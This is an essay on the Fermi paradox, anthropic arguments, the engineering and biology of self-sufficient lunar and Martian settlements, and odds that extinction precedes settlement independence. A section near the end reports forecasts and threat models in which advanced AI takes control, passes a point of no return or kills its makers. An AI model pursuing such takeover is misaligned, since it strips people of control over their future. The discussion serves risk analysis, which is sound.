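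Nothing we can see appears to have completed all nine steps, so at least one must be extremely improbable. Hanson called this barrier the Great Filter. If it is behind us, humanity is "rare and lucky", in the words of *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026). If it is ahead of us, we will probably never reach the last step. The easier the early steps turn out to be, the worse our prospects look, so finding life that arose independently on Mars would be bad news.

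Life began fairly soon after the Earth cooled, but this does not show that the first steps were easy. To explain why, Hanson gives an example in which you have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so you will almost always fail. But in the rare cases when you open all five, the 10-hour and 100-hour locks each take about 14 minutes on average. Anyone who succeeds within the limit will have passed all the hard steps quickly, however hard they were.

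The hard steps should also be roughly evenly spaced, and the fossil record shows about five roughly equal periods between major changes. This is modest evidence that some of the filter is behind us, although Hanson notes that several of those changes coincided with environmental changes. Brewer and colleagues conclude that life could be very rare even though it started early on Earth.

Even if the filter is ahead of us, it need not be extinction. Travel between stars might be too difficult, or civilizations might choose not to attempt it. The absence of visible aliens is evidence only about expansion large enough to see from across space. A civilization with secure towns on three planets in its own system could last a billion years without our noticing. So a settlement on Mars could still be useful as insurance even if the filter stops us from reaching other stars.

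Self-destruction would also have to end nearly every civilization to explain the silence. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, point out that a 99% rate of self-destruction would explain little, because the remaining 1% of civilizations could still spread. AI fits this explanation particularly poorly. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes Garrett's proposal that AI ends or destabilizes civilizations before they can establish themselves on several planets, but argues that a civilization with AI and autonomous industry could easily send out at least quiet probes. An AI that had killed its makers might well send them too, so destruction by AI would not explain the absence of visible aliens.

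Our galaxy could be inhabited even if no one has visited Earth. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues modelled a galaxy in which settlements eventually die out and only some worlds are suitable, and found that clusters of settled systems can persist for a long time beside large empty regions. They also cite a calculation that radio searches so far have covered a share of the search space comparable to a small pool's share of the ocean. Our failure to find aliens nearby is therefore weaker evidence that they don't exist, though these findings do less to explain why no civilization has visibly transformed another galaxy.

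### How surprising is an empty galaxy?

Sandberg and colleagues argue that there was never much of a paradox. People usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying factors such as the share of stars with planets and the share of those planets where life begins. These estimates tend to use a single best guess for each factor, which hides how little anyone knows.

Suppose, as a toy example, that the chance of a civilization arising at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is less than 1 in 10⁴³. But drawing each factor at random from its range leaves the galaxy empty 21% of the time. The average number of civilizations is still about 100, but a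 few low factors can leave a galaxy with none.

For the real calculation, Sandberg and colleagues used ranges based on current scientific knowledge. The most uncertain factor was how easily life begins, which they thought could vary by some 200 orders of magnitude. Before considering the lack of visible aliens, they found a 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. Accounting for it raised this to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on which observations they included and what those observations could have detected.

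The silence must therefore lower some of the estimates, mostly the most uncertain ones. The median chance that life begins on a suitable planet fell from 64% to 9% in the mildest case and almost to zero in the most extreme. The median lifetime of a detectable civilization never fell by much more than half. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct.

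This answers much of Hanson's worry, but only while we know so little about how life began. According to the paper, the conclusion could change if scientists reduced the uncertainty about past steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude. Finding that life arose independently on Mars might do that. Even if the absence of visible aliens is only weak evidence of danger, it isn't evidence of safety, so the result gives no reason to lower estimates that come from studying nuclear war or AI.

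### When the self-indication assumption raises the risk

The self-indication assumption makes humanity's outlook seem worse. It favours universes with many observers in our exact position, in a young civilization in an unoccupied region 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) applies this assumption to a universe in which some civilizations spread from galaxy to galaxy. If most civilizations expanded, they would fill space and leave fewer positions like ours. The assumption therefore favours universes in which civilizations like ours are common but seldom expand.

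Let *q* be the chance that a civilization at our stage goes on to expand. Olson and Ord find that one should divide the prior probability of each value of *q* by *q* itself, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

P(q) → P(q)/q

How much this matters depends on your starting beliefs. Suppose you were 99% sure that nine in ten civilizations expand, and gave a 1% chance that only one in a thousand does. After the update, you should be about 90% sure that only one in a thousand does.

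To expand, a civilization must survive each danger on the way and then choose to spread. The same rule applies separately to the chance of passing each stage, so every independent cause of failure becomes more likely, including extinction. Civilizations that prefer to stay at home therefore cannot account for the whole increase in the chance of failure. This reasoning covers only dangers that all civilizations at our stage face, and it does not change the odds of any danger unique to Earth.

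The increase could also be small. In the forecasting tournament, the two groups put the chance of surviving to 2100 at 94% and 99%. Someone who thought those figures equally likely to be the chance of surviving such dangers would move only to 51% in favour of the lower one. As with universal doomsday, the update is large only for people who already take seriously the idea that almost nobody survives.

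Searching the sky and finding no expanding civilizations would not reverse the increase. Beginning to expand ourselves would, but by then the reassurance would be of little use. People could test the theory sooner, because the same reasoning strongly favours low travel speeds. Someone who considered maximum practical speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light equally likely should become 99.9% confident in the lower one. Olson and Ord say that if very fast spacecraft began to look practical, that would also discredit their pessimism about survival.

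### Which conclusions depend on which assumptions?

| Conclusion | What it assumes | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity will last 5,100 to 7.8 million more years (Gott) | We live at a random time in our species' history and know nothing else that bears on its lifespan | Knowledge of actual dangers |
| Far fewer people will live than a long future would contain (Carter and Leslie) | Self-sampling, without self-indication, and no other civilizations | Self-indication, or many other civilizations |
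| Few civilizations last long, so ours probably will not (Gerig and colleagues) | Self-sampling, without self-indication, and many civilizations | Self-indication, or good reason to think that survival is common |
| Some step towards filling the universe is extremely improbable (Hanson) | Some civilizations that could expand would do so, and we would notice | Civilizations that are widespread but hard to see |
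| The silence tells us little about our own extinction (Sandberg and colleagues) | The origin of life is far more uncertain than later steps, with no extra weight for universes that have more observers | Evidence that life begins easily |
| Every universal risk of failing to expand is higher than it seems (Olson and Ord) | Self-indication, possible expansion between galaxies, and great uncertainty about how common civilizations are | Rejecting self-indication, or proof that very fast travel is practical |

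Anyone who uses the self-indication assumption to dismiss the doomsday argument should also apply it when thinking about aliens. Rejecting the assumption avoids Olson and Ord's conclusion, but then the doomsday argument needs another answer. One possible answer is to reject self-sampling too, and deny that a person's birth rank is evidence about how many people will follow. Philosophers have not agreed on which of these positions to take, so it would be unwise to let any of them move us far from an estimate based on actual dangers.

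## How soon could a settlement survive without Earth?

Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory judges in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (October 2026) that a Moon outpost supplied from Earth could plausibly be running within 10 to 20 years, but that nobody can date a settlement that would survive if the supplies stopped. Providing air, water and power is hard but fairly well understood. He cannot say when settlers could make every essential part locally or raise healthy children generation after generation.

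### Stocks that must not run out

Turyshev applies the same balance to every essential material, whether it is oxygen, water, nitrogen or a drug:

change in stock = local production + imports − losses − amounts tied up in growth

An independent settlement has to keep every stock above a safe minimum with imports at zero. Recycling reduces the losses, but only local production can make up for the rest. If production falls short, the settlement can last for

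(stock − safe minimum) / yearly shortfall.

Suppose 1,000 people each use 4 kg of water a day, and the settlement recovers 98% of it, as the International Space Station does with the water it collects. The settlement would lose about 29 tonnes a year, so a usable reserve of 200 tonnes would last seven years. With 99.9% recovery, the reserve would last 137 years. With 98% recovery and a plant that extracted 30 tonnes a year from local ice, the water would last as long as the plant kept working. The essential supply that runs out first sets the limit for the whole settlement, so one with enough water for 137 years but enough antibiotics for only three would have a limit of three years.

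Food takes the most energy. Each person needs roughly 50 square metres of crops, so 1,000 people need five hectares, and lighting those crops would take 6.7 megawatts on average. Less than 2% of that electricity would end up as energy in the food. In Lunar Palace 365, a sealed habitat on Earth, crews lived for 370 days while recycling 98.2% of their materials, including all their oxygen and all the water for their own use. That is encouraging, though an earlier sealed habitat, Biosphere 2, unexpectedly lost oxygen to microbes and to chemical reactions in the building.

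People don't use up nitrogen by breathing, but it escapes through seals and airlocks, at about 5 tonnes a year in Turyshev's example. Settlers on Mars could replace it from the planet's thin air, which is 2.6% nitrogen. The Moon has no such supply, so a lunar town would probably have to import it at first.

### Repairs have to be faster than depletion

A settlement whose supplies balance over the year could still lose everyone in an afternoon if a breakdown cut off a vital service. Turyshev therefore adds a rule that the time needed to detect a fault, isolate it and restore the service must be shorter than the time until the first affected reserve runs out, which depends on the fault.

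| Failure | Example | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Air leak | A hole 10 cm square in a 1,000 m³ compartment | 2 to 3 minutes until a fifth of the pressure is gone |
| Carbon dioxide removal stops | 1,000 people in 100,000 m³ of sealed air | About 16 hours until the level has risen tenfold |
| Oxygen production stops | The same people and air | Nearly 5 days until a seventh of the oxygen is gone |
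| A delivery to Mars fails | One missed launch opportunity | 52 months between arrivals, all of it on stores |

A radio signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so settlers could not get advice from Earth in time to deal with a serious leak.

The settlement must also refill its reserves before the next breakdown. If the water plant fails for ten days in every 35, it has to do 35 days' work in 25, so it needs 1.4 times the capacity of a plant that never fails. If it had 1.25 times, another 15 tonnes of untreated wastewater from the 1,000 residents would accumulate in each cycle, and any tank would eventually overflow. A second water plant would help, unless both depended on the same generator and that generator failed.

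### Equipment for 1,000 people

Turyshev assumes that each resident needs 30 tonnes of equipment, half of it factory machinery, vehicles and tools. About 1.5 tonnes per resident would wear out each year, and population growth of 1% a year would require another 0.3 tonnes per resident. The settlement would therefore have to import or make about 1.8 tonnes of equipment per resident each year.

If Earth supplied all of its equipment, the settlement would need 11.8 megawatts of electricity on average. Making the equipment locally would raise that to 19.5 megawatts, with a range of 17 to 26 depending on how long it lasts. NASA has asked industry for a lunar reactor of at least 100 kilowatts, and the settlement would need 195 reactors of that minimum size to supply 19.5 megawatts. These planning figures are only a guide to the scale, because nobody has run a factory on Mars to find out how fast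 it wears out.

Wear also limits how large a settlement can become. A settlement of 1,000 people needs 30,000 tonnes of equipment. If it began with 3,000 tonnes and made 1,000 tonnes a year, it would level off at about 19,900 tonnes, because replacing worn equipment would then take everything it made. If it made 3,000 tonnes a year, it would reach 30,000 tonnes in 13 years.

Shielding would weigh more than all the equipment but be much simpler to provide. On the surface of Mars, cosmic rays would give an unprotected person about 232 millisieverts of radiation a year. Turyshev's planning allowance is 10 millisieverts a year, which is not a proven safe level. To meet it, settlers would need more than 6 tonnes of soil or rock above every square metre of living and working space, or 157,000 tonnes for 1,000 people. Robots moving 100 tonnes a day could put this in place in a little over four years,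 before anyone arrived. Even if the habitat had a thicker cover, equal to three metres of rock, residents could spend only about 45 minutes a day outside without exceeding the allowance, so robots would have to do most of the outdoor work too.

Supplying a city of a million from Earth would be harder than transporting its people. If the population grew steadily to a million over a century through immigration, 100 passenger flights a year with 100 seats each would be enough. But if Earth still supplied all the equipment, the final year would require 18,100 cargo landings of 100 tonnes each, mostly to replace worn-out items.

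### The last one per cent

A settlement that made 99% of its equipment by weight could still depend completely on Earth for the last 1%. Steel beams and habitat walls are heavy and fairly simple. Computer chips, seals, catalysts and drugs weigh very little, but each needs its own long chain of materials and machines to make it.

Turyshev illustrates this with a factory on Mars that makes 100 tonnes of some product a year. Over ten years, including a three-year start-up, Earth would have to deliver 419 tonnes instead of 1,000, a large saving for a supplied outpost. But even at full output, the factory would need 16 tonnes of imported ingredients and parts a year. If those deliveries stopped, production would end once the spares ran out.

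Cheap rockets could delay independence, because the less it costs to send a pump from Earth, the harder it is to justify building a pump factory on Mars. A settlement run as a business would therefore tend to keep importing the things it would need to make for itself after a catastrophe. Someone would have to pay for the local factories as insurance.

Medicine has the same problem, and it also expires. A blood analyser on the space station uses refrigerated cartridges that last six months, and packing more would not help, because they would all expire together. Of 91 medicines on the station with shelf-life records, 54 have a labelled life of three years or less. Many drugs remain usable after that date, so a settlement would not lose all its medicines at once. But over several decades, it would have to make its own medicines and the tests to check that they were safe.

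### Births in low gravity

No human has been conceived or born in space, and no mammal has completed a life cycle there. Gravity is 38% of Earth's on Mars and 17% on the Moon. Nobody knows whether either is enough for a healthy pregnancy and childhood.

Researchers have tested separate stages of mammalian reproduction. Mouse embryos developed for four days on the space station, and freeze-dried mouse sperm stored there for almost six years produced offspring after fertilization on Earth. Rats have spent part of a pregnancy in orbit. Female mice that spent 42 days in space became pregnant after their return. Their daughters had fewer litters and pups than normal, and their granddaughters had fewer eggs in reserve. The cause could have been radiation, weightlessness or the stress of launch and landing.

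Studies of adult animals also raise concerns about partial gravity. When researchers used a centrifuge to give mice in orbit two-thirds of Earth's gravity, the muscle functions they measured stayed normal. At one-third, which is much closer to Martian gravity, the centrifuge only partly protected the mice's muscles. After less than four weeks in simulated lunar gravity, mice had almost 30% less spongy bone in part of the thigh than mice on the ground.

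Whether people born on Mars can have healthy children may determine how soon a settlement could survive without Earth, because more money cannot shorten the wait for an answer. Doctors would have to wait at least twenty years after the first births, until those children were old enough to have their own. They would also need many births, since even 300 babies born without a particular defect would show only that its rate was probably below 1%. A stable settlement of 1,000 people would have about 13 births a year, so it would take 23 years to reach 300. Unlike adult settlers, the children could not choose to accept the risk, which is a good reason to begin with many generations of animals.

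Settlers might avoid the problem by using rotation to simulate gravity. Two small modules joined by a long cable and turning twice a minute would match Earth's gravity if each were 224 metres from the centre of rotation. On Mars, a rotating building of about the same size could achieve this with floors tilted at 68°. The engineering looks feasible, but nobody has lived in a rotating habitat for long, and rotation would not resolve the question about radiation.

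### How many people would it take?

The smallest workable population depends on which shortage one is trying to avoid: genetic diversity, labour or industrial skill.

For genetics, Turyshev uses a standard formula for how inbreeding builds up. With N people contributing equally to each generation, the inbreeding after G generations is

F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2N))^G.

A settlement would need roughly 390 such people to keep F below 5% for 40 generations, or about a thousand years, and 1,990 to keep it below 1%. Neither limit is a known safety threshold. The real population would have to be larger, because it would also include children, old people and adults who have no children. Frozen sperm and embryos could add diversity without adding settlers.

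Published estimates of how many people a long voyage would need vary widely. In 2014, the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended at least 14,000, partly to leave a margin for disasters. In 2018, Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated that 98 could be enough if the group followed strict rules about who had children with whom.

The amount of work a settlement requires sets a different minimum population. A post staffed day and night needs about five people who each work 1,800 hours a year. Twenty such posts would need 97 people, not counting teachers or midwives. In 2020, Jean-Marc Salotti estimated a minimum of 110 settlers by comparing the hours of work needed on Mars with the hours available. His estimate depends on how long each task takes on Mars, which nobody has measured.

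Sustaining industry probably requires a larger minimum population than any other need, and nobody has a reliable figure for it. A few hundred people might avoid inbreeding and keep the air plant running, but they could hardly master every trade needed to make computer chips and antibiotics. Automation could greatly reduce the number of workers, but the settlement would also need spare parts for the robots.

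In *Feeding One Million People on Mars* (2019), Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt estimated that a settlement growing to the size of a city would take about 100 years to become self-sufficient in food alone. It would live on crops, insects and lab-grown meat, and would need large food imports until then.

### What SpaceX and NASA plan

On 8 February 2026 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX was giving priority to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon over one on Mars. He thought the Moon city could be built in under ten years, while a Mars city would take more than 20. According to The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania*, he chose the Moon because ships can leave for it every ten days and arrive in two, while they can leave for Mars only every 26 months and take about six months to arrive. SpaceX can therefore correct its mistakes much faster on the Moon. He still expected to begin a Mars city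 in five to seven years.

A first town may be quicker to build on the Moon than on Mars but take longer to become independent of Earth. Robert Zubrin, a longtime advocate of settling Mars, called the plan "a huge mistake", partly because the Moon lacks the resources for a self-sustaining city. The Moon's scarce nitrogen and weaker gravity support his view. A city could also be "self-growing" in that it builds its own walls, yet still depend on Earth for every computer chip.

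Musk has a poor record of predicting when SpaceX will reach Mars. According to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon*, he suggested in 2016 that SpaceX could land there by 2018, later moved the date to 2022, and in 2025 aimed to send five uncrewed ships in 2026.

His rocket, Starship, has made progress since the February announcement. Spaceflight Now's *Starship returns to Earth; rocket splashes down north of Hawaii* (2026) reported that it reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026, after 13 suborbital tests. On the next flight, in November, it released 26 satellites, spent more than 20 hours in space and returned to Texas, where the launch tower's mechanical arms caught the spacecraft. The booster missed its planned catch and came down in the sea, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by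 launch tower* (2026).

Reusing the spacecraft should make cargo cheaper, but a trip to the Moon or Mars requires refuelling in orbit. In March 2026, auditors described a lunar landing that would need more than ten tanker flights, and SpaceX had not yet demonstrated the fuel transfer.

NASA's plans are more modest. Artemis II flew astronauts around the Moon and back in 2026. Artemis III will practise docking with a lunar lander in Earth orbit, and Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) reported in October that the mission was on schedule. Live Science reports that the first landing, Artemis IV, is planned for early 2028 and the second for late 2028. NASA then intends to land at least once a year, and a White House order calls for work on a permanent outpost to begin by 2030.

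The spacesuits could delay the first Artemis landing. NASA's inspector general concluded that they might not be ready until 2031, according to *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III*, although the manufacturer, Axiom, still expects to have them ready for 2028. Even if every date holds, only two people will land on the first mission, and they will stay on the surface for about a week.

### Why independence has no date

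Turyshev considers lunar outposts supplied from Earth, pilot factories and experiments with artificial gravity realistic within 10 to 20 years, given steady funding. He has low confidence that the first crewed Mars mission will happen between 2036 and 2046. Broad local industry would take several more decades.

Even a working first settlement would grow slowly. If its capacity grew by 5% a year, beyond what was needed to replace worn equipment, it would take 46 years to increase tenfold. Growing from 1,000 people to a million would take about 138 years at that rate, or 69 years at 10%.

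It would also be hard to know when a settlement had become independent. Surviving five years without deliveries might show only that it had five years of spare parts. In a convincing test, the residents would have to replace worn-out machines, including the machines that make other machines, and finish with their stores as full as when they began. It would take about 30,000 years of trouble-free operation, added up across many similar settlements, to show from experience alone that such a settlement had a 99% chance of lasting a century. Engineers would have to rely instead on testing individual parts and deliberately causing breakdowns.

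Advances in AI and robotics could shorten the industrial work considerably, but they would do less to speed up the biological work. Even if the first children were born off Earth in 2045, which would be very early, they would probably not have children of their own until about 2070. Doctors would have to wait until then to begin learning whether a population there could sustain itself through births.

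## Which is likely to come first, extinction or an independent settlement?

Nobody can predict when a settlement would become independent, but we can ask how the odds of extinction coming first change with different dates. The simplest method is to give extinction and independence each its own constant yearly probability and work out which is likely to happen first.

### A race at constant speed

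Suppose that extinction has a constant hazard rate h, and that a settlement becomes independent at a constant rate s. For extinction to win at time t, neither event can have happened earlier, which has probability e^(−(h + s)t), and extinction must then strike. Adding this up over all times gives

chance of extinction first = ∫₀^∞ h e^(−(h + s)t) dt = h / (h + s).

If the average wait for a settlement is 100 years, s is 1/100, or 1% per year. Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 over a century works out to about 0.18% per year. The chance that catastrophe comes first is then 0.18 / (0.18 + 1), or about 15%. But Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which includes futures with survivors, so 15% overstates the chance that extinction comes first. The superforecasters' estimate of 1% by 2100 is for extinction itself. It works out to about 0.013% per year, which gives a 1.3% chance that extinction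 comes first.

The 100 years is only an example. Other waits give these results:

| Average wait for a settlement | Superforecasters (1% by 2100) | Tournament experts (6% by 2100) | Ord (1 in 6 per century, existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 0.6% | 4% | 8% |
| 100 years | 1.3% | 7% | 15% |
| 300 years | 4% | 19% | 35% |
| 1,000 years | 11% | 44% | 65% |

Catastrophe is more likely to come first only if the average wait for it is shorter than the average wait for a settlement. The average wait for catastrophe is about 550 years at Ord's rate and about 7,800 years at the superforecasters' rate. So on most published estimates, a settlement would probably come first if people could build one within a century or two.

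The formula assumes that an independent settlement is possible. If there were a 5% chance that it never would be, the superforecasters' 1.3% would rise to about 6%, because extinction would eventually come first in all of those cases. Most of the extra risk would lie thousands of years away, though.

### Why constant rates mislead

If the yearly chance of independence stays constant and the average wait is 100 years, the chance of independence within the next 30 years is 26%. That is hard to believe, because doctors will need decades just to learn whether people born off Earth can have healthy children. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* more realistically sets the earliest possible date as the starting date plus the time needed for the longest chain of tasks that must be done in order. Engineers can test reactors while biologists breed mice, but researchers can't study the children of people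 born off Earth until those people have grown up.

Correcting for this makes little difference if the danger is constant. If a settlement became independent in exactly 100 years, the chance of a catastrophe happening first would be 17% instead of 15%, based on Ord's figure.

The timing of the danger matters much more. If a total risk of 1 in 6 were spread evenly over the century, a huge effort that made the settlement ready in 50 years instead of 100 would cut the chance of extinction coming first from 17% to 9%. If all the danger came in the next ten years, the chance would stay at 17%, because the settlement wouldn't be ready in time on either schedule. If it all came in the second half of the century, the faster settlement would always be ready first. Two people could therefore agree on the total risk and on how fast a settlement could grow, yet disagree about whether there was any point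 in hurrying.

### AI could arrive decades before a settlement

AI is the danger that people most often expect within a few years. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predicted dates for advanced AI much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development substantially. They mean AI that a company would choose, working without human researchers, over the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

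These forecasts predict what AI will be able to do and don't estimate the probability that anyone will die. Lifland and colleagues think the danger would be great because companies are not on track to make such a system share human aims. But even after a capable system exists, extinction would require several further steps, each of which could fail or take years.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) separates dates that people tend to run together, including when AI gains a given capability, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, when AI openly takes over, and when every person is dead. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and considers it possible but unlikely that people will lose control of the future that year.

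In a comparison of when extinction and independent settlement might happen, the point of no return may matter more than the date the last person dies. If AI systems took control in 2035 and a settlement became independent in 2100, the settlement would exist only because those systems had allowed it.

The forecast for 2027 may well be too early. It rests largely on a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the speed-up.

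Tadepalli also doubts the staff polls that some analysts used to explain the acceleration. In those polls, Anthropic researchers reported working up to 12 times faster with AI. By his calculation, even a sevenfold gain would mean the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI researchers' answers to a similar question imply a gain of only about 1.3 times. Even if AI takes over AI research, it may still need data from other fields before it can outperform experts in them.

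These are good objections to the date, but they hardly affect which is likely to come first. Doctors are unlikely to know before about 2070 whether a population off Earth could sustain itself, so Lifland and colleagues' date would have to be about four decades too early before a settlement had a chance of being ready first. Turyshev makes the general point that a few years of warning are no use unless an independent settlement already exists, because construction takes decades.

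Evan Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at at least 10%. Suppose it is 10% and no settlement can be ready by then. Suppose also that the risk of extinction afterwards falls to the superforecasters' rate, and that a settlement takes another 100 years on average. The chance of extinction coming first is then 10% plus 1.3% of the remaining 90%, or about 11%. Halving the later wait would lower the total by only about half a percentage point, so someone who accepts Hubinger's figure should put almost all of their effort into making AI safe and very little into hurrying a settlement.

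A slowdown in AI development would change which comes first only if it lasted a long time. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A two-year pause might be very valuable for safety research, but it would be too short to raise a generation on Mars. AI could also help a settlement come first if it stayed under control and its robots did most of the building.

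### Collapse as a third outcome

Extinction is not the only thing that could stop a settlement. If civilization collapsed on Earth, the rockets would stop too, and a half-built town on Mars would die when its spare parts ran out. With c as the yearly rate of collapse, the chance that the settlement comes first is

s / (h + c + s).

Suppose, for illustration, that c is 0.2% per year. With an average wait of 100 years and the superforecasters' extinction rate, a settlement comes first 82% of the time, collapse 16% and extinction 1%. Survivors of a collapse might rebuild and try again, so a full answer has to include the chances of recovery and of success in later attempts.

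A writer who uses the name Arepo published two calculators for this purpose on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. They divide history into seven states:

- **Extinction**, from which nobody returns.
- **Preindustrial**, with technology from before the first industrial revolution.
- **Industrial**, with factories but no weapons that could bring civilization down.
- **Current time of perils**, which began with nuclear weapons in 1945.
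- **Future time of perils**, in which people have suffered a serious setback and again have technology that could cause another.
- **Multiplanetary**, with at least two self-sustaining settlements, each able to found more if all the others disappeared.
- **Interstellar**, with self-sustaining settlements around at least two stars, or lasting safety by some other route.

The user supplies the chance of moving from each state to each of the others. The calculator then works out the chance of eventually becoming interstellar, which it treats as safety for good. For any state, this is

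P(state) = the sum, over every possible next state, of (chance of moving there) × P(next state),

where P is 0 for extinction and 1 for interstellar. For example, suppose there were a 60% chance of going from the present to a multiplanetary state, a 35% chance of falling to a preindustrial one and a 5% chance of extinction. If the chance of success were 0.78 from the multiplanetary state and 0.23 from the preindustrial one, the chance from today would be 0.60 × 0.78 + 0.35 × 0.23, or 0.55. People can collapse and rebuild many times before reaching either end.

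The simple calculator uses the same probabilities however many times civilization has collapsed. The full calculator has about 65 inputs and lets the probabilities change. It measures technology in "progress years" since 1945, so a depression or a small war can set technology back a decade without causing a collapse. The yearly risk from dangerous technology rises along an S-shaped curve and then levels off. By default, each new civilization takes longer to reach a given level of technology, because its predecessors used up the most accessible resources. Once people live on more than one planet, every extra settlement lowers the risk.

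Arepo published results from both. The engineer David Denkenberger, who co-founded a charity that works on feeding people after global disasters, supplied his own inputs for the full version.

| Version and inputs | From today | After collapse to a preindustrial state | After collapse to an industrial state | Once multiplanetary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Arepo | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
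| Full, Arepo, pessimistic | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Full, Arepo, optimistic | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Full, Denkenberger | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

All of these numbers follow from personal guesses. Arepo took some starting values from forecasts, economic history and published risk estimates, but says the inputs are ultimately made up and claims no special expertise. The two cases from the full version differ by 32 percentage points although the same person chose both, and Arepo's own view is closer to the pessimistic one. The calculators are useful mainly for finding out which guesses most affect the result.

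The first column gives the chance of eventually reaching the stars, perhaps after several collapses, not the chance that a settlement comes before extinction. In the full version's default settings, people must become multiplanetary before they can become interstellar, so dividing the "today" figure by the "multiplanetary" figure gives roughly the chance of ever becoming multiplanetary. That chance is about 67% in Arepo's pessimistic case, 85% with Denkenberger's inputs and 97% in the optimistic case. Extinction would come first in the remaining 33%, 15% and 3%.

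These losses are mostly higher than the 1.3% from the race formula, partly because they cover every attempt until the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable. Neither calculator separates AI from other dangers, which Arepo considers a serious gap. Nuclear weapons could threaten civilization for centuries, but soon after it arrives, advanced AI might determine whether civilization survives.

The results also show why a collapse matters to someone who cares only about the distant future. In the simple version, falling to a preindustrial state lowers the chance of success from 0.52 to 0.23, a drop equal to 56% of the loss from extinction. Preventing two such collapses would be worth slightly more than preventing one extinction. In the optimistic case, the loss from the same fall is only 17% of the loss from extinction, and the loss from a fall to an industrial state is almost zero.

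Even a delay in progress makes it less likely that a settlement comes first. Arepo gives the example of a depression that sets progress back ten years while the risk of a major collapse is 0.2% per year. The delay adds about two percentage points to the chance that a collapse comes before a settlement. If a collapse cuts the chance of eventual success by a fifth, the depression reduces humanity's long-term prospects by about 0.4%.

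### Would survivors rebuild?

The optimistic and pessimistic cases differ largely over how hard rebuilding would be. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how long a collapse lasts from whether people can recover from it. Two disasters with similar losses could have very different results if one spared the knowledge and organization needed for rebuilding and the other destroyed them.

Florian Jehn, in *How long until recovery after collapse*, estimates that going from hunting and gathering to modern industry would take about 5,000 years under good conditions, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He allows roughly 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to build complex societies and 500 to industrialize. The 2,500-year figure has the best support because it comes from the histories of 23 regions, several of which developed independently. A study of radiocarbon dates found that most prehistoric falls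 in population took 100 to 500 years to reverse. But societies with more frequent setbacks recovered faster, and modern civilization has had little experience recovering from them.

Jehn is much less sure that people would complete every stage. Humans lived without farming for most of the past 200,000 years, perhaps because the climate was too unstable. Industrialization arguably happened only once, in Britain, and then spread. He thinks survivors would probably return to a preindustrial level within a few thousand years, but is unsure whether they would get further.

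Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, was more optimistic. She expected recovery to go 3 to 90 times faster than civilization's original development, because survivors would have books, engines to take apart and plenty of scrap. On that basis, she estimated that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years in the best case and 1,000 to 33,000 in a pessimistic one. She put the chance of recovery at 97% to 99.99%.

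That last figure is more reassuring than it should be. Rodriguez got it by estimating the chance that a natural disaster would kill everyone during the wait, using an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 per year. The calculation assumes that people will eventually rebuild if they stay alive, which is the main thing in doubt. She has since said that parts of this draft, written in 2019 and 2020, are probably wrong, and that she now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

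Fuel is another obstacle. Smelting metal and making glass, concrete and artificial fertilizer take a great deal of heat, most of which comes from fossil fuels, according to Gizmodo. People have already burned much of the easily reached coal. But survivors could melt down cars and bridges instead of mining ore, and Rodriguez thought that simple tools and knowledge of soils would let one farmer feed five other people. That would be enough for towns and workshops. A space programme needs far more energy and many more specialists, so people could live comfortably again and still never build another Mars rocket.

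Over 5,000 years of recovery, the natural risk would be at most about 0.6% at the rate Rodriguez used. The greater danger would come if they regained modern technology, because they would again have weapons able to destroy civilization and no settlement elsewhere. Arepo's simple version puts the chance of success at that stage at 0.28, compared with 0.52 today. People might be more careful the second time, though, if they remembered what had happened.

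Repeated collapses could also leave too little time between them to establish an independent settlement. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years. In their model, civilization uses up a stock of resources and collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for a fixed period and restarts with part of the original stock. Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run. How fast people used resources and what share they regained after a collapse usually mattered most.

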